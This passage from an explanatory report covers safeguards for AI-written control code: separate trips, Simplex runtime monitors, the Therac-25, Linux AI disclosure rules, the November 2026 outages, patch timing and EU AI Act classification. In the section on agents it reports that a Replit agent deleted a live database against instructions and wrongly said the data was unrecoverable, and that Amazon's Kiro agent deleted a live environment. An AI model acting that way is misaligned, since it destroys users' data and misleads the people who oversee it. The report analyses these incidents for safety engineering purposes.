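A system can limit the harm from faulty generated code if something the code cannot influence can bring the plant to a safe state. Engineers can install a separate safety system, isolate programs that share a computer, or have a simple controller take over from a complicated one. In each case, they assume that proofs and reviews will miss some faults. They then need less evidence that the generated code is correct, but a lot of evidence that the protection works.

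### A separate trip for the reactor

Suppose the fertiliser plant stops treating the AI-written interlock as a safety function. Engineers move the program to the controller that runs the reactor from day to day, and add a high-level trip with its own level switch at 95%, its own logic and its own valve in the acid line. If the switch detects liquid or loses its signal, the valve closes.

The flawed program now does much less harm. When LT-104's cable breaks with the level at 60%, the program still holds the acid valve open, but 35 minutes later the level reaches 95% and the trip closes the second valve. The plant loses some production, and its staff discover the fault.

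The interlock originally needed SIL 3, with at most one failure in 2,000 demands, because the plant's existing shut-off works only nine times in ten. If engineers assume that the generated program prevents no overflows, the trip has to meet that target instead. Somebody still has to do the SIL 3 work, but on a device so simple that it may not need software.

The calculation assumes that the generated program threatens an overflow at most once in ten years, so the program must still meet that limit. If a bug raised the rate to once a year, the trip would have to fail no more than once in 20,000 demands, which is SIL 4. By the earlier formula for failure-free tests, showing a rate of once in ten years with 95% confidence takes about 30 years of operation without a threatened overflow, compared with the 1,200 years calculated earlier for the SIL 3 target. Fifty sites would accumulate those 30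 years in seven months, with the trip protecting them throughout.

A shared sensor would undo most of the benefit. If the plant saved money by connecting the trip to LT-104, the trip would still react to a broken cable. But if crystals kept LT-104's reading at a normal 60%, the trip and the generated program would both act on the false reading, however good the trip's logic.

Separate devices can also fail together if people neglect them. A petrol tank at the Buncefield oil depot in England had a gauge for the staff and an independent switch meant to stop the filling. According to the Competent Authority Strategic Management Group's *Buncefield*, the tank overflowed in December 2005 because the gauge stuck and the switch was inoperable. The explosion that followed injured 43 people. Staff had known that the gauge tended to stick, and nobody had understood how to set the switch properly. HSE's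 *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites* warned other companies that such a system works only if people install and test it correctly.

Testing matters because a trip can be broken for years before anyone needs it. If a switch fails at a rate of λ per year and engineers test it every *T* years, the chance that it is broken at a random moment is about:

λ*T* ÷ 2

A switch that fails once a century and is tested yearly would be broken one time in 200 when it is needed, which is ten times the trip's whole allowance. Monthly tests would reduce this to one in 2,400. That is within the allowance but leaves little of it for the chance of a stuck valve, so the plant would probably need a second switch.

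### Keeping programs apart on one computer

Extra hardware is harder to fit into a car or an aircraft, but partitioning lets a critical program share a computer with a less trusted one. Memory partitioning gives each program its own area of memory, and the processor blocks attempts to write anywhere else. Time partitioning gives each program fixed turns on the processor. If the critical program always gets the first 20 milliseconds of every 100, a generated program stuck in an endless loop can waste only the other 80.

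The University of Illinois' *Attack-Resilient Simplex (ARSimplex) Architecture for Autopilot System* describes one way to limit the harm. The design runs normal control software in one environment and a secure controller in another, using a processor's virtualisation features, which make one chip behave like several computers.

Partitioning assumes that the software and hardware enforcing it are correct, so they need at least as much evidence of correctness as the most critical program. It also can't protect against the failure of something the programs share, such as the power supply. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) describes plans to put the trusted controller on a separate configurable chip, where operating-system faults can't affect it.

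More fundamentally, partitioning does not check whether a program's decisions are sensible. The flawed interlock stays within its allotted memory and finishes on time, but still leaves the acid valve open.

### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture checks decisions by combining an unverified high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software during operation. Much recent work on Simplex concerns embedded models, but the monitor can supervise generated code in the same way.

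Sha illustrates the principle with the example of sorting a list. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list but not add, remove or change any items, and then check that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final list is always correct, no matter who or what wrote the fast program.

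Commands to a machine are harder to check because often nobody can say which command is correct. Sha's solution is to allow any command that leaves the machine in a state from which the safe controller can still recover. The Boeing 777 uses a similar approach. Its normal flight controller is complex, while its secondary controller uses simpler control laws from the Boeing 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within limits that the secondary one can handle.

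Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain that a state can be acceptable now and still make an accident inevitable. A car approaching a wall at speed *v* can stop in time only if:

*v* ≤ √(2*ad*)

Here *a* is the car's maximum braking and *d* is its distance from the wall. At 25 metres, with braking of 8 metres per second squared, the limit is 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h. A monitor that waited for a collision would be useless, because a car doing 100 km/h at that distance can no longer brake in time.

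The reactor trip is a very small version of Simplex, in which the monitor is a level switch and the safe controller closes a valve. If the tank fills by one percentage point a minute and the valve takes two minutes to close, the trip must act by 98%, so 95% is early enough. If the plant later installed a pump that filled the tank at five points a minute, the trip would have to act by 90%, and 95% would be too late even though neither the trip nor the generated code had changed. Hobbs and colleagues warn that safety guarantees become invalid when the real system differs significantly from the model behind them.

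The monitor does not depend on how the main controller works, so engineers don't have to verify the monitor again when the main controller changes. This would be useful for a plant whose AI tools revise its control code every month. The untrusted main controller can also be a person. In 2016, a system of this kind pulled an F-16 out of a dive after its student pilot passed out.

In its original design, Simplex works only if both the monitor and the safe controller are trustworthy (Mehmood et al., 2021). The monitor also needs well-chosen limits. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) says that the architecture depends on switching rules that are safe without sacrificing too much performance. If the monitor stops production every week, staff have a reason to disable it. Engineers can tune the limits by testing, but *Assuring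 Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) cautions that limits found this way do not provide formal guarantees.

The system also needs a safe state to switch to. The fertiliser reactor mixes two inflows in proportion, so closing the acid valve while ammonia keeps flowing might create a different hazard. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its backup may have to fly it in circles.

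Simplex also adds cost, parts that can fail and places to attack. Hobbs and colleagues advise against such monitors when a simple main controller would be good enough. A 20-line interlock probably needs nothing more elaborate than the trip.

### When software replaced the interlocks: the Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. Hospitals installed 11, and between June 1985 and January 1987 the machines gave patients massive overdoses in six accidents, some of them fatal. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the accidents from sources such as lawsuits and regulators' files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

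An earlier model, the Therac-20, had mechanical safety interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the electron beam. For the Therac-25, AECL relied more on software for these functions and did not duplicate all the hardware protections. One person wrote the software over several years, starting from code for a still older model. Several tasks shared data without proper coordination, so the result could depend on which acted first. FirstEnergy's alarm program had a similar fault in 2003.

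AECL excluded programming errors from its 1983 safety analysis because it assumed that testing had reduced them. It gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹ without justification. This confidence also affected how the company handled complaints. After an overdose in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, AECL told the hospital that an overdose was impossible and suggested an electrical problem. The hospital found no electrical problem and put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later, the machine gave another patient an overdose.

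The Therac-20 contained the same software error that Leveson and Turner link to the deaths in Tyler, but its hardware interlocks limited the consequences and nobody was injured. The interlocks also helped to hide the error, which nobody recognised until after the Therac-25 accidents. The Therac-20's safe record was therefore poor evidence that its code could work safely without the interlocks. Staff at the fertiliser plant should investigate every time its trip operates, or they may credit the program with safety that the trip provided.

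AECL eventually added a hardware circuit that stops the beam after one pulse if the radiation is at an unsafe level. Leveson and Turner describe it as an independent defence against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors. They also argue that no single bug explains the accidents, since fixing individual flaws as they were found had not made the machine safe. Three decades later, Leveson notes in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that companies still use. If the same AI model wrote the code for both the controller and its backup, one misunderstanding could make both fail.

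### How low-stakes code reaches high-stakes systems

AECL's reuse of old routines shows how code can become more dangerous without anyone editing it. The same can happen when a control-system maker uses a free library that a volunteer wrote for websites. The Linux operating system runs industrial equipment as well as many phones and web servers. Cloud services also pose a difficulty because a supplier can change the code overnight. If the reactor's controller took its acid limits from a cloud service, a change made for another customer could affect the tank.

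Safety standards have rules for software that existed before the project. Under the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the developer can show that the software's makers followed the standard, that the software is proven in use, or that a later assessment provides enough evidence to make up for the missing history. IEC 62304, the standard for medical software, calls such software SOUP (software of unknown provenance). A manufacturer that uses SOUP in a higher-risk device must specify what the software needs to do, review its published list of faults, and consider what could happen if it fails.

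These rules don't depend on whether a person or an AI wrote the code, but frequent AI rewrites could make the second route harder to use. A record of safe use applies to a particular version in similar conditions. If an agent rewrites a library every month, its users may never build up enough experience with one version. The third route may then be the only practical one for a popular library, and it becomes expensive if the assessor has to start again after each rewrite.

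### What a software bill of materials reveals

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. It typically gives each component's name, version, supplier and dependencies. If version 2.3 of a library for converting sensor signals proved faulty, a company with SBOMs for the software at its 50 sites could quickly identify which sites used it.

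An SBOM usually doesn't reveal who wrote the code. The minimum contents that the US Commerce Department published in 2021 include an "author", but this means whoever made the SBOM. Some newer formats can describe AI models embedded in software, but they don't identify ordinary code that a model wrote. If an AI agent rewrites half of a library, the SBOM may show only a new version number.

AI can also make an SBOM less complete. If a model copies or rewrites part of a library instead of importing the library, the SBOM may omit it, and a search for the faulty version would then miss the copy. An SBOM also wouldn't show that the reactor code keeps using an old reading, because it lists components but doesn't record whether they behave safely.

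### What Linux decided about AI contributions

Open-source projects could record AI authorship themselves, and Linux tried this in 2026. Its first policy came out with version 7.0 of the kernel, the core of the operating system. *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (It's FOSS, 2026) reports that changes made with AI help were supposed to carry an "Assisted-by" tag, and that a person had to be accountable for each change.

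Brauner (2026), in *coding-assistants*, soon objected that naming specific models in the tag gave their makers free advertising and provided little useful information. Jonathan Corbet noted in the same discussion that at least one maintainer was removing the tags before accepting changes. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10% of 18,533 changes in Linux 7.3 had the tag, although developers believed AI use was much more common. Many contributors didn't know about the rule, and others ignored it.

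A missing tag was therefore weak evidence that code had been written without AI. If AI had helped with 40% of the changes, a third of the untagged ones would have involved AI.

By November, the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* no longer required the tag. It still allows only a human to sign off a change, and requires that person to review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. Maintainers still wanted to know how contributors had made a change, according to a report on the developers' discussion quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026). The suggestion was to include this information in the message that accompanies the change, but not in the permanent log. A plant engineer investigating a fault years later would then have to search old emails for it.

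Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, argues that the important thing is for developers to understand their code, and compares banning AI to banning compilers. His first point is sound, but the comparison is weaker for critical systems, because a compiler has to meet a precise specification and a language model does not. Accountability is also limited because Linux's licence disclaims any warranty, so a plant that uses Linux still has to show that its own system is safe.

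The kernel's developers also use AI to review changes, running several leading models on each one to filter out invented problems (Posch, 2026, *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*). This helps less with mistakes that the models share.

Posch also writes that most open-source projects ban or heavily restrict AI contributions, but gives no count. Such bans are as hard to enforce as the Linux tag, since a contributor can use AI without mentioning it. A company that builds critical systems from open-source software should assume that some of it is AI-written, and choose checks and protections that would be adequate whether or not it is.

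## What has happened when AI sped up changes to live infrastructure?

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, outages in the United States hit Microsoft's email, air travel, the bank JPMorgan Chase and the National Security Agency (NSA). AI probably contributed indirectly to the NSA's outage, and perhaps to the bank's, because it had helped find security flaws that engineers then had to fix. Nobody has shown that AI-written code caused any of these outages. The outage that stopped flights nationwide apparently had nothing to do with AI.

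Press reports often describe an outage as "linked to AI", which could mean several things:

- AI wrote the code that failed.
- AI found a flaw, and the fix that people installed broke something else.
- An AI agent acted on the live system, for example by deleting a database.
- AI played no known part, although somebody suspected it.

Stricter checks on AI-written code would not help an agency that broke its own network by installing a fix written by people, so that problem needs a different remedy.

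### The ground stop of 13 November

At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 13 November, systems became unstable at 17 of the 22 Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) centres that direct high-altitude flights, according to Hanson's *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (2026). The FAA stopped nearly all departures until 8:15 p.m. The more than 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely. The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026) reports that more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers were disrupted over three days.

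*What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop* (Scribner, 2026) describes a failure in the network that controllers depend on for radar data and radio conversations. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, was installing a new router at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, when the network began to receive 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. This seems to have overwhelmed its older equipment. The network stabilized after L3Harris blocked traffic from El Dorado and from a radar site in Texas. The FAA then switched off the relevant broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers.

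The official explanation has since changed. On the evening of the outage, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that old analogue systems had run into trouble while new digital equipment kept working. On 30 November, L3Harris (2026) reported that two types of router were incompatible, and that a recent switch from copper to fibre on one circuit had made the problem worse. Years of testing had not revealed the incompatibility. The next day the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, told a House committee that "a bad installation and a bad configuration" had exposed a design flaw that nobody had noticed until three elements combined (Burke, 2026, *L3Harris Technologies*). Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which made the new device, replies that the device worked as L3Harris had configured it and is not a router.

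AI has no role in any of these accounts. Reporters asked about SMART, an AI system that the FAA had recently introduced to give controllers recommendations. Duffy said that SMART could not have contributed because it has no connection to STARS or ERAM, the systems controllers use to track aircraft (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*). Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin later suggested on television that AI might have been responsible, citing unnamed technology executives. The findings of 30 November and 1 December do not support his suggestion.

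### The NSA and the banks

The NSA's outage has the clearest link to AI. PHP is a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. According to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026), PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October for two critical flaws that security researchers had reported after audits with OpenAI and Google models. The NSA's classified internal network went down on 17 November.

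The NSA said only that it had suffered "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance". The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, attributed the outage to security patches for a PHP vulnerability (Price and Claman, 2026, *Jay Clayton addresses concerns amid widespread tech outages*), and CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites multiple other sources for the same explanation. If the patches were the October ones, AI helped to find the flaws and people broke the network while fixing them. It is less clear that anybody rushed, because the outage came almost four weeks after the PHP fixes and the NSA called the work scheduled.

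The evidence about the banks is weaker. On Monday 16 November, many JPMorgan Chase customers could not get into their accounts. The bank blamed "a software bug in an on-premise hardware system" and said the problem was not cyber-related (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026, *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays*). But a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, linked both the NSA's outage and "the banking outages" to badly installed patches (Forlini, 2026, *'A failure of implementation'*). The Washington Sun similarly reported, citing three unnamed people, that Wall Street executives and the NSA had told members of Congress about rushed fixes for AI-found flaws. Stanciuc (2026) repeats this in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* but notes that her publication had not verified it.

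JPMorgan and Warner's office could both be right, because the bug might have been in a patch, or a patch might have triggered an old bug. The bank's statement mentions neither possibility. *AI speeds up the detection of software bugs* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, called the outage an "isolated incident" but plans a thorough investigation. The number of banks affected is also in dispute. Forlini reports that Bank of America and Wells Fargo also had outages, but Bussewitz and Sweet report that Bank of America's own services were working, and that other banks' customers had trouble when they dealt with Chase.

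We can learn little about AI from the other outages that week. In *NSA Down*, Skinner and Miller list a Microsoft 365 outage that began on 12 November and later problems with Apple Pay. According to Stanciuc, none of the organisations involved has called its outage an attack, and most blamed upgrades that went wrong.

### Were the outages connected?

Clayton told a House committee on 18 November that these were "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes" (Gooding, 2026, *Trump admin defends response to tech, FAA outages at House hearing*). He saw no evidence of a link between them, and the FBI found no sign of malicious activity.

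This doesn't contradict Warner's office, because separate incidents can share a contributing cause. Clayton himself said at the hearing that the rate of patching was increasing (Matishak, 2026, *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*). Reuters' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reports a similar view from outside government.

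Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 security flaws in October 2026, up from about 170 a year earlier. If the same share of fixes broke something, there would be about eight times as many breakages. However, companies install many fixes in one bundle, so the number of outages need not rise as quickly. Large systems also fail in ordinary weeks, so showing that patching had made outages more common would require counting them over many months and finding out how many followed a patch. One bad week isn't enough evidence, especially when its largest outage came from a router installation.

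### Agents that damaged live systems

In the best-known cases where AI did the damage itself, people had given a coding agent access to a live system. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. He had told it to make no more changes, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent told him he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones and promised a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

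The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that, in a similar case, Amazon's coding agent Kiro had chosen to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. This interrupted a tool that customers use to track their cloud spending, in one region of China, for 13 hours in December 2025. Amazon replied that user error, not AI, was to blame, because the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool.

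Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the same environment. But companies give people broad permissions partly because they expect an experienced engineer to hesitate before deleting something that customers are using. An agent may not hesitate, so the same permissions may be too broad for it. Amazon's remedy, mandatory peer review for access to live systems, is consistent with this.

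In March 2026 the Financial Times also reported that Amazon's retail engineers were reviewing a series of outages, some of which involved AI-assisted changes. Amazon replied that only one incident involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. It said an engineer in that incident had followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal page. This incident comes closest to AI writing the faulty code, because a person carried out a change that AI had got wrong.

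| Incident | Cause given | AI's most likely role |
|---|---|---|
| FAA ground stop | Incompatible routers, bad installation and a design flaw | None known |
| NSA network | Maintenance to patch PHP | Found the flaws |
| JPMorgan Chase | A software bug, or a badly installed patch | May have found the flaws |
| Microsoft 365 and Apple Pay | No confirmed link to AI-found flaws | None known |
| Replit | Agent deleted a live database | Acted on the live system |
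| Amazon's Kiro | Agent deleted an environment, with permissions that were too broad | Acted on the live system |
| Amazon's retail site | Engineer followed inaccurate AI advice | Proposed the faulty change |

### How often does AI-written code cause outages?

No incident in the table is a confirmed case of AI-written code failing in use. Such cases probably exist, but companies seldom say who or what wrote the code behind an outage.

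*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81% of engineering leaders said their organisation had suffered an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. This widely reported figure comes from Undo, which surveyed 300 leaders at large American and British companies in July and August 2026. Undo sells debugging tools, so it benefits if people worry about bugs.

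The survey counted companies with at least one incident linked to AI, so it can't show what share of incidents involved AI. If a large company has 20 incidents in six months and AI-written code has a 10% chance of contributing to each, the chance that at least one involves AI is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The 81% figure is therefore compatible with AI playing no part in nine out of ten incidents. The leaders also judged for themselves which incidents were linked to AI, and Stokel-Walker gives no equivalent figure for code written by people.

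The leaders also estimated that 35% of AI-generated code goes into use before their engineers fully understand it, a less prominent result that may matter more for control software. If the estimate is roughly right, an engineer deciding at night whether to reverse a failed change may be reading the code for the first time.

### The danger of waiting

A utility or a bank could avoid faulty patches by testing each one for weeks, but attackers could use the flaw it fixes in the meantime. News of the PHP flaws leaked early. By 26 October, five days after the fixes came out, attackers had broken into servers that a researcher had left vulnerable as decoys, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). Nobody had reported mass exploitation by then, but a company that tested the fixes for two weeks would have spent most of that time exposed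 to attacks known to work.

The choice is between two risks:

expected loss = (days of testing × daily chance of an attack × cost of an attack) + (chance of a bad patch × cost of a bad patch)

Suppose an attack through the flaw would cost a bank $50 million and has a 0.1% chance of happening on any day before the bank installs the patch. Each day of delay then costs $50,000 on average. Suppose also that a bad patch would cause a $5 million outage, and that testing reduces the chance of one from 2% to 0.5% after a day and to 0.2% after eight days:

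| Testing | Expected loss from attack | Expected loss from a bad patch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 day | $50,000 | $25,000 | $75,000 |
| 8 days | $400,000 | $10,000 | $410,000 |

One day of testing is best here because it removes most of the patch's risk, and another week would remove little more. If attackers published a working method and the daily chance of an attack rose to 1%, each day's delay would cost $500,000, and the bank should install the patch at once.

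Longer testing makes sense for a controller with no internet connection. If the daily chance of an attack were one in 100,000 and the other figures stayed the same, eight days of testing would add only $4,000 in risk and give the lowest total, $14,000. The case for testing would be even stronger if a bad patch could also disable an interlock and cause an acid spill. A rule such as "patch everything within three days" would therefore be too slow for some systems and too fast for others.

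These figures are invented, and a real company would find the chance of an attack especially hard to estimate. Past attacks offer a rough guide. Kitson cites the security company VulnCheck, which counted 100,000 publicly documented vulnerabilities in 2026 and more than 1,300 that attackers had used. That is about 1.3%, so most flaws can wait for a proper test. But nobody knows in advance which ones attackers will choose, and AI may help them use more.

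People who install patches say they have too little time for such choices. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that teams can't always test every update fully, because there are so many and attackers can exploit the known flaws. Bank of America has hired 1,000 contractors to fix flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model exposed, on top of 3,000 of its own staff. Steinhauer expects the work to peak, then decline as companies repair their underlying software.

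Steinhauer compares the outages to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which is disruptive but better than a collapse. The comparison supports patching, but not the way some companies do it. A highway department announces the closure and sets up a diversion, while bank customers have lost access to their money without warning. Mullin has proposed that companies tell their customers before a large upgrade.

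An organisation can sometimes reduce the risk of delaying a patch without installing anything. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their websites. This reduced service for visitors but made the organisations harder to attack. A plant could similarly disconnect a vulnerable controller from the office network while engineers test the patch, provided the controller can run the process safely on its own.

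### Staged rollout

Staged rollout, which CrowdStrike adopted after its 2024 outage, limits how many machines a bad patch can reach. A company with 10,000 servers might update 100 on the first day, 1,000 on the second and the rest on the third, stopping if anything went wrong. A patch that crashed every server it was installed on would then crash 100 servers instead of 10,000.

When the change fixes a security flaw, the company may stay exposed until the last stage is complete, because an intruder may need only one vulnerable server to enter its network. The company can shorten that exposure by updating its internet-facing servers first, but customers would then be more likely to notice a failure in the first stage.

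Staging also fails if a fault on one machine can spread to the others. The FAA's upgrade was in effect staged, since L3Harris worked site by site and 68 similar devices had caused no trouble. Then a single installation disrupted centres across the country because its traffic could reach the whole network. By the earlier formula for failure-free tests, the 68 successes show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one installation in 23 would fail. Bedford says the FAA is replacing 2,000 routers, so that rate would allow nearly 90 failures. Limiting how much traffic one site can send would protect the network better than a longer run of successful installations.

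### Rollback

Rollback means returning a system to the last version that worked. To do this quickly, a company has to keep the old version ready and decide in advance what should trigger it. For example, a bank might roll back a patch automatically if twice as many payments as usual fail within ten minutes of its release. This takes the decision away from engineers who may be reluctant to admit that their change has failed.

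Rolling back a security patch brings back the flaw, so the company should restrict access to the system at the same time. Rollback also can't reverse everything that happened while the bad version was running. Lemkin recovered his database because a copy existed, but restoring an earlier version of an interlock can't undo an acid spill. Rollback can help a plant resume work, but equipment that can hurt people within minutes still needs a separate trip to prevent the accident.

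### Test replicas

A test replica is a copy of the live system on which engineers can try a change without affecting anyone. Amit Shah, who runs the company InstaLILY AI, told Forlini that AI can find a flaw in seconds without identifying what else the fix will break, and that the person who approves the fix sees "a recommendation, not the systems it touches." On a good replica, that person could see the fix's effects before it reached customers.

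Replicas are hardest to build for old infrastructure, which may need them most. A copy of the FAA's network would have to include 20-year-old routers, new devices, and both copper and fibre circuits. Engineers would then have to choose which combinations to test. With 20 types of equipment, there are 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible groups of three, before anyone varies the settings. L3Harris had tested and qualified its equipment for years, but the failure occurred only when three elements combined.

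AI could help here by trying many more combinations than people have time for, as long as it works on the replica. A coding agent is also much safer there, because engineers can make another copy if it deletes the replica's database. They can then send the changes that work to the live system through the same staged rollout as any other change.

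## What do laws and regulators require of each kind of work?

The EU's AI Act regulates AI-generated pictures and AI models that help protect infrastructure, but it almost certainly does not treat a model that only writes control code as high-risk. The finished code falls under the same laws as any other software in a machine or plant. Those laws mostly hold the company that makes or sells the product responsible, whoever or whatever wrote the code.

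### How the AI Act divides AI systems

The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, and the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended it. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

The Act sorts AI systems by their use. It bans a few uses, imposes heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, requires disclosure for some others and barely regulates the rest. Most duties fall on the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name, or on the deployer, which uses the system in its work.

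| Use in the EU | What the Act requires | Who must act | Starting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated poster with an invented face | A machine-readable mark | Provider of the image generator | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for generators already on sale |
| Deepfake in a campaign ad | A label | The campaign | 2 August 2026 |
| Nudification app | Ban | Provider and deployer | 2 December 2026 |
| Model that guards a water supply | High-risk duties | Provider and water company | 2 December 2027 |
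| Model in a lift's safety system | High-risk duties, if the lift needs outside assessment | Provider and deployer | 2 August 2028 |
| Model that only drafts PLC code | Probably no high-risk duties | Nobody | None |

### Labels for deepfakes

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that AI-generated content must now carry marks that software can detect, and that deepfakes also need a label. The AI Act counts a picture as a deepfake only if it resembles real people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear genuine. A concert poster with an invented violinist would therefore need the mark but probably no label. If the poster instead showed a realistic AI-generated photograph of a real soprano in a hall she has never visited, it would need both.

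The duty is lighter when a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work. The maker must still disclose it, but in a way that doesn't spoil the work. A filmmaker who uses a generated likeness of a dead actor could probably disclose it in the credits. If a European campaign ran an attack ad like the one that showed James Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon, the case would be harder to judge, because the campaign could call the ad satire while some viewers believed it.

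The labelling rule mostly does not apply to private individuals. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that "deployer" excludes anyone using AI for a "personal non-professional activity". A student who fakes a picture of a classmate as a joke has no duty under the Act to label it, although other laws may forbid the picture.

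### The ban on nudification

Labels do little to help the people shown in sexual deepfakes, as explained earlier, and the EU chose a ban instead. From 2 December 2026, nobody may market an AI system whose purpose is to make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

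The ban can also apply to an ordinary image generator that its provider never meant for this purpose. The provider breaks the law if such pictures are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The Omnibus's examples of safeguards include training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. The provider must also correct misuse that people report. Fines for breaking the Act's bans can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, compared with €15 million or 3% for most other breaches.

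The definition leaves out much of what people objected to in Grok's images, because it excludes realistic pictures of partly undressed people if they show no intimate parts or sexual activity. The Center for Countering Digital Hate counted anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, so its estimate of three million images doesn't show how many the ban would have covered. Privacy or harassment law would probably apply instead to someone who asked an AI for a bikini picture of a colleague.

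The ban on *using* such a system also applies only to deployers, so it doesn't cover purely personal use. National criminal law has to deal with cases such as a student making a fake nude image of a classmate. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states to make it a crime, by June 2027, to share manipulated intimate images without consent where the sharing is likely to cause serious harm.

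### When infrastructure AI is high-risk

AI that serves as a safety component in critical infrastructure is high-risk because a failure could endanger many people. Its provider will have to manage risks, document the system, design it to keep logs and allow human oversight, and show that it is accurate and secure. The infrastructure company will have to follow the provider's instructions and assign competent people to watch the system. The provider can assess its own compliance without an outside body.

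These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them to December 2027 because the technical standards and many national authorities were not ready. A system will be exempt if the same type and model was on the market before the new date, unless its design later changes significantly. Public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

The category covers only digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It does not cover fertiliser plants, so even a neural network that controlled the acid valve would not be high-risk under this category. The network could still be high-risk as part of a regulated product, such as pressure equipment.

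The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) narrow the category further. The AI must directly protect the physical infrastructure, and a member state must have officially designated the company using it as critical. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) points out that an identical system at an undesignated company would fall outside the category. Legal duties could therefore apply to a model that protects one town's water but not to the same model in another town.

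Some examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* are hard to reconcile. The document classes AI that detects anomalies in a power grid as high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as shutdowns, but not if it detects anomalies for a human operator to check. The same control-room tool could easily do both.

Another example excludes AI that warns a grid's control room of a coming outage. The European Commission reasons that a false warning causes no outage and that the tool is only one of several precautions. But a missed warning can be much worse than a false one. FirstEnergy's alarm program did not switch any power lines, but when it stopped giving alarms in 2003, operators did not know that their grid was failing. An AI version of that program could fall outside the high-risk class under the Commission's reasoning.

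The amended Act may not support such a narrow reading. A component still counts as a safety component if its failure endangers people or property, whatever its purpose. Under a new paragraph, AI systems whose failure "would endanger health and safety" also qualify, even if people use them only for convenience or efficiency. The draft guidelines predate this amendment, and courts will ultimately decide how to interpret the Act.

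The draft does not count AI used solely for cybersecurity as a safety component of critical infrastructure, although the CrowdStrike outage showed that a security program alone can stop hospital computers.

### Is a model that writes control code a "safety component"?

Suppose an engineer at a designated water company asks a model to write the code for an interlock that limits chlorine flow, then checks the code and loads it onto a PLC. Is the model high-risk because the interlock directly protects people?

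An AI model that writes code for a chlorine system is probably not a safety component, mainly because it isn't part of that system. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat an AI system as a safety component of a product when it is part of that product, or is meant to be. The model stays on the engineer's computer or in a data centre, and the chlorine system runs without it. The Commission's infrastructure examples also don't include a code-writing tool.

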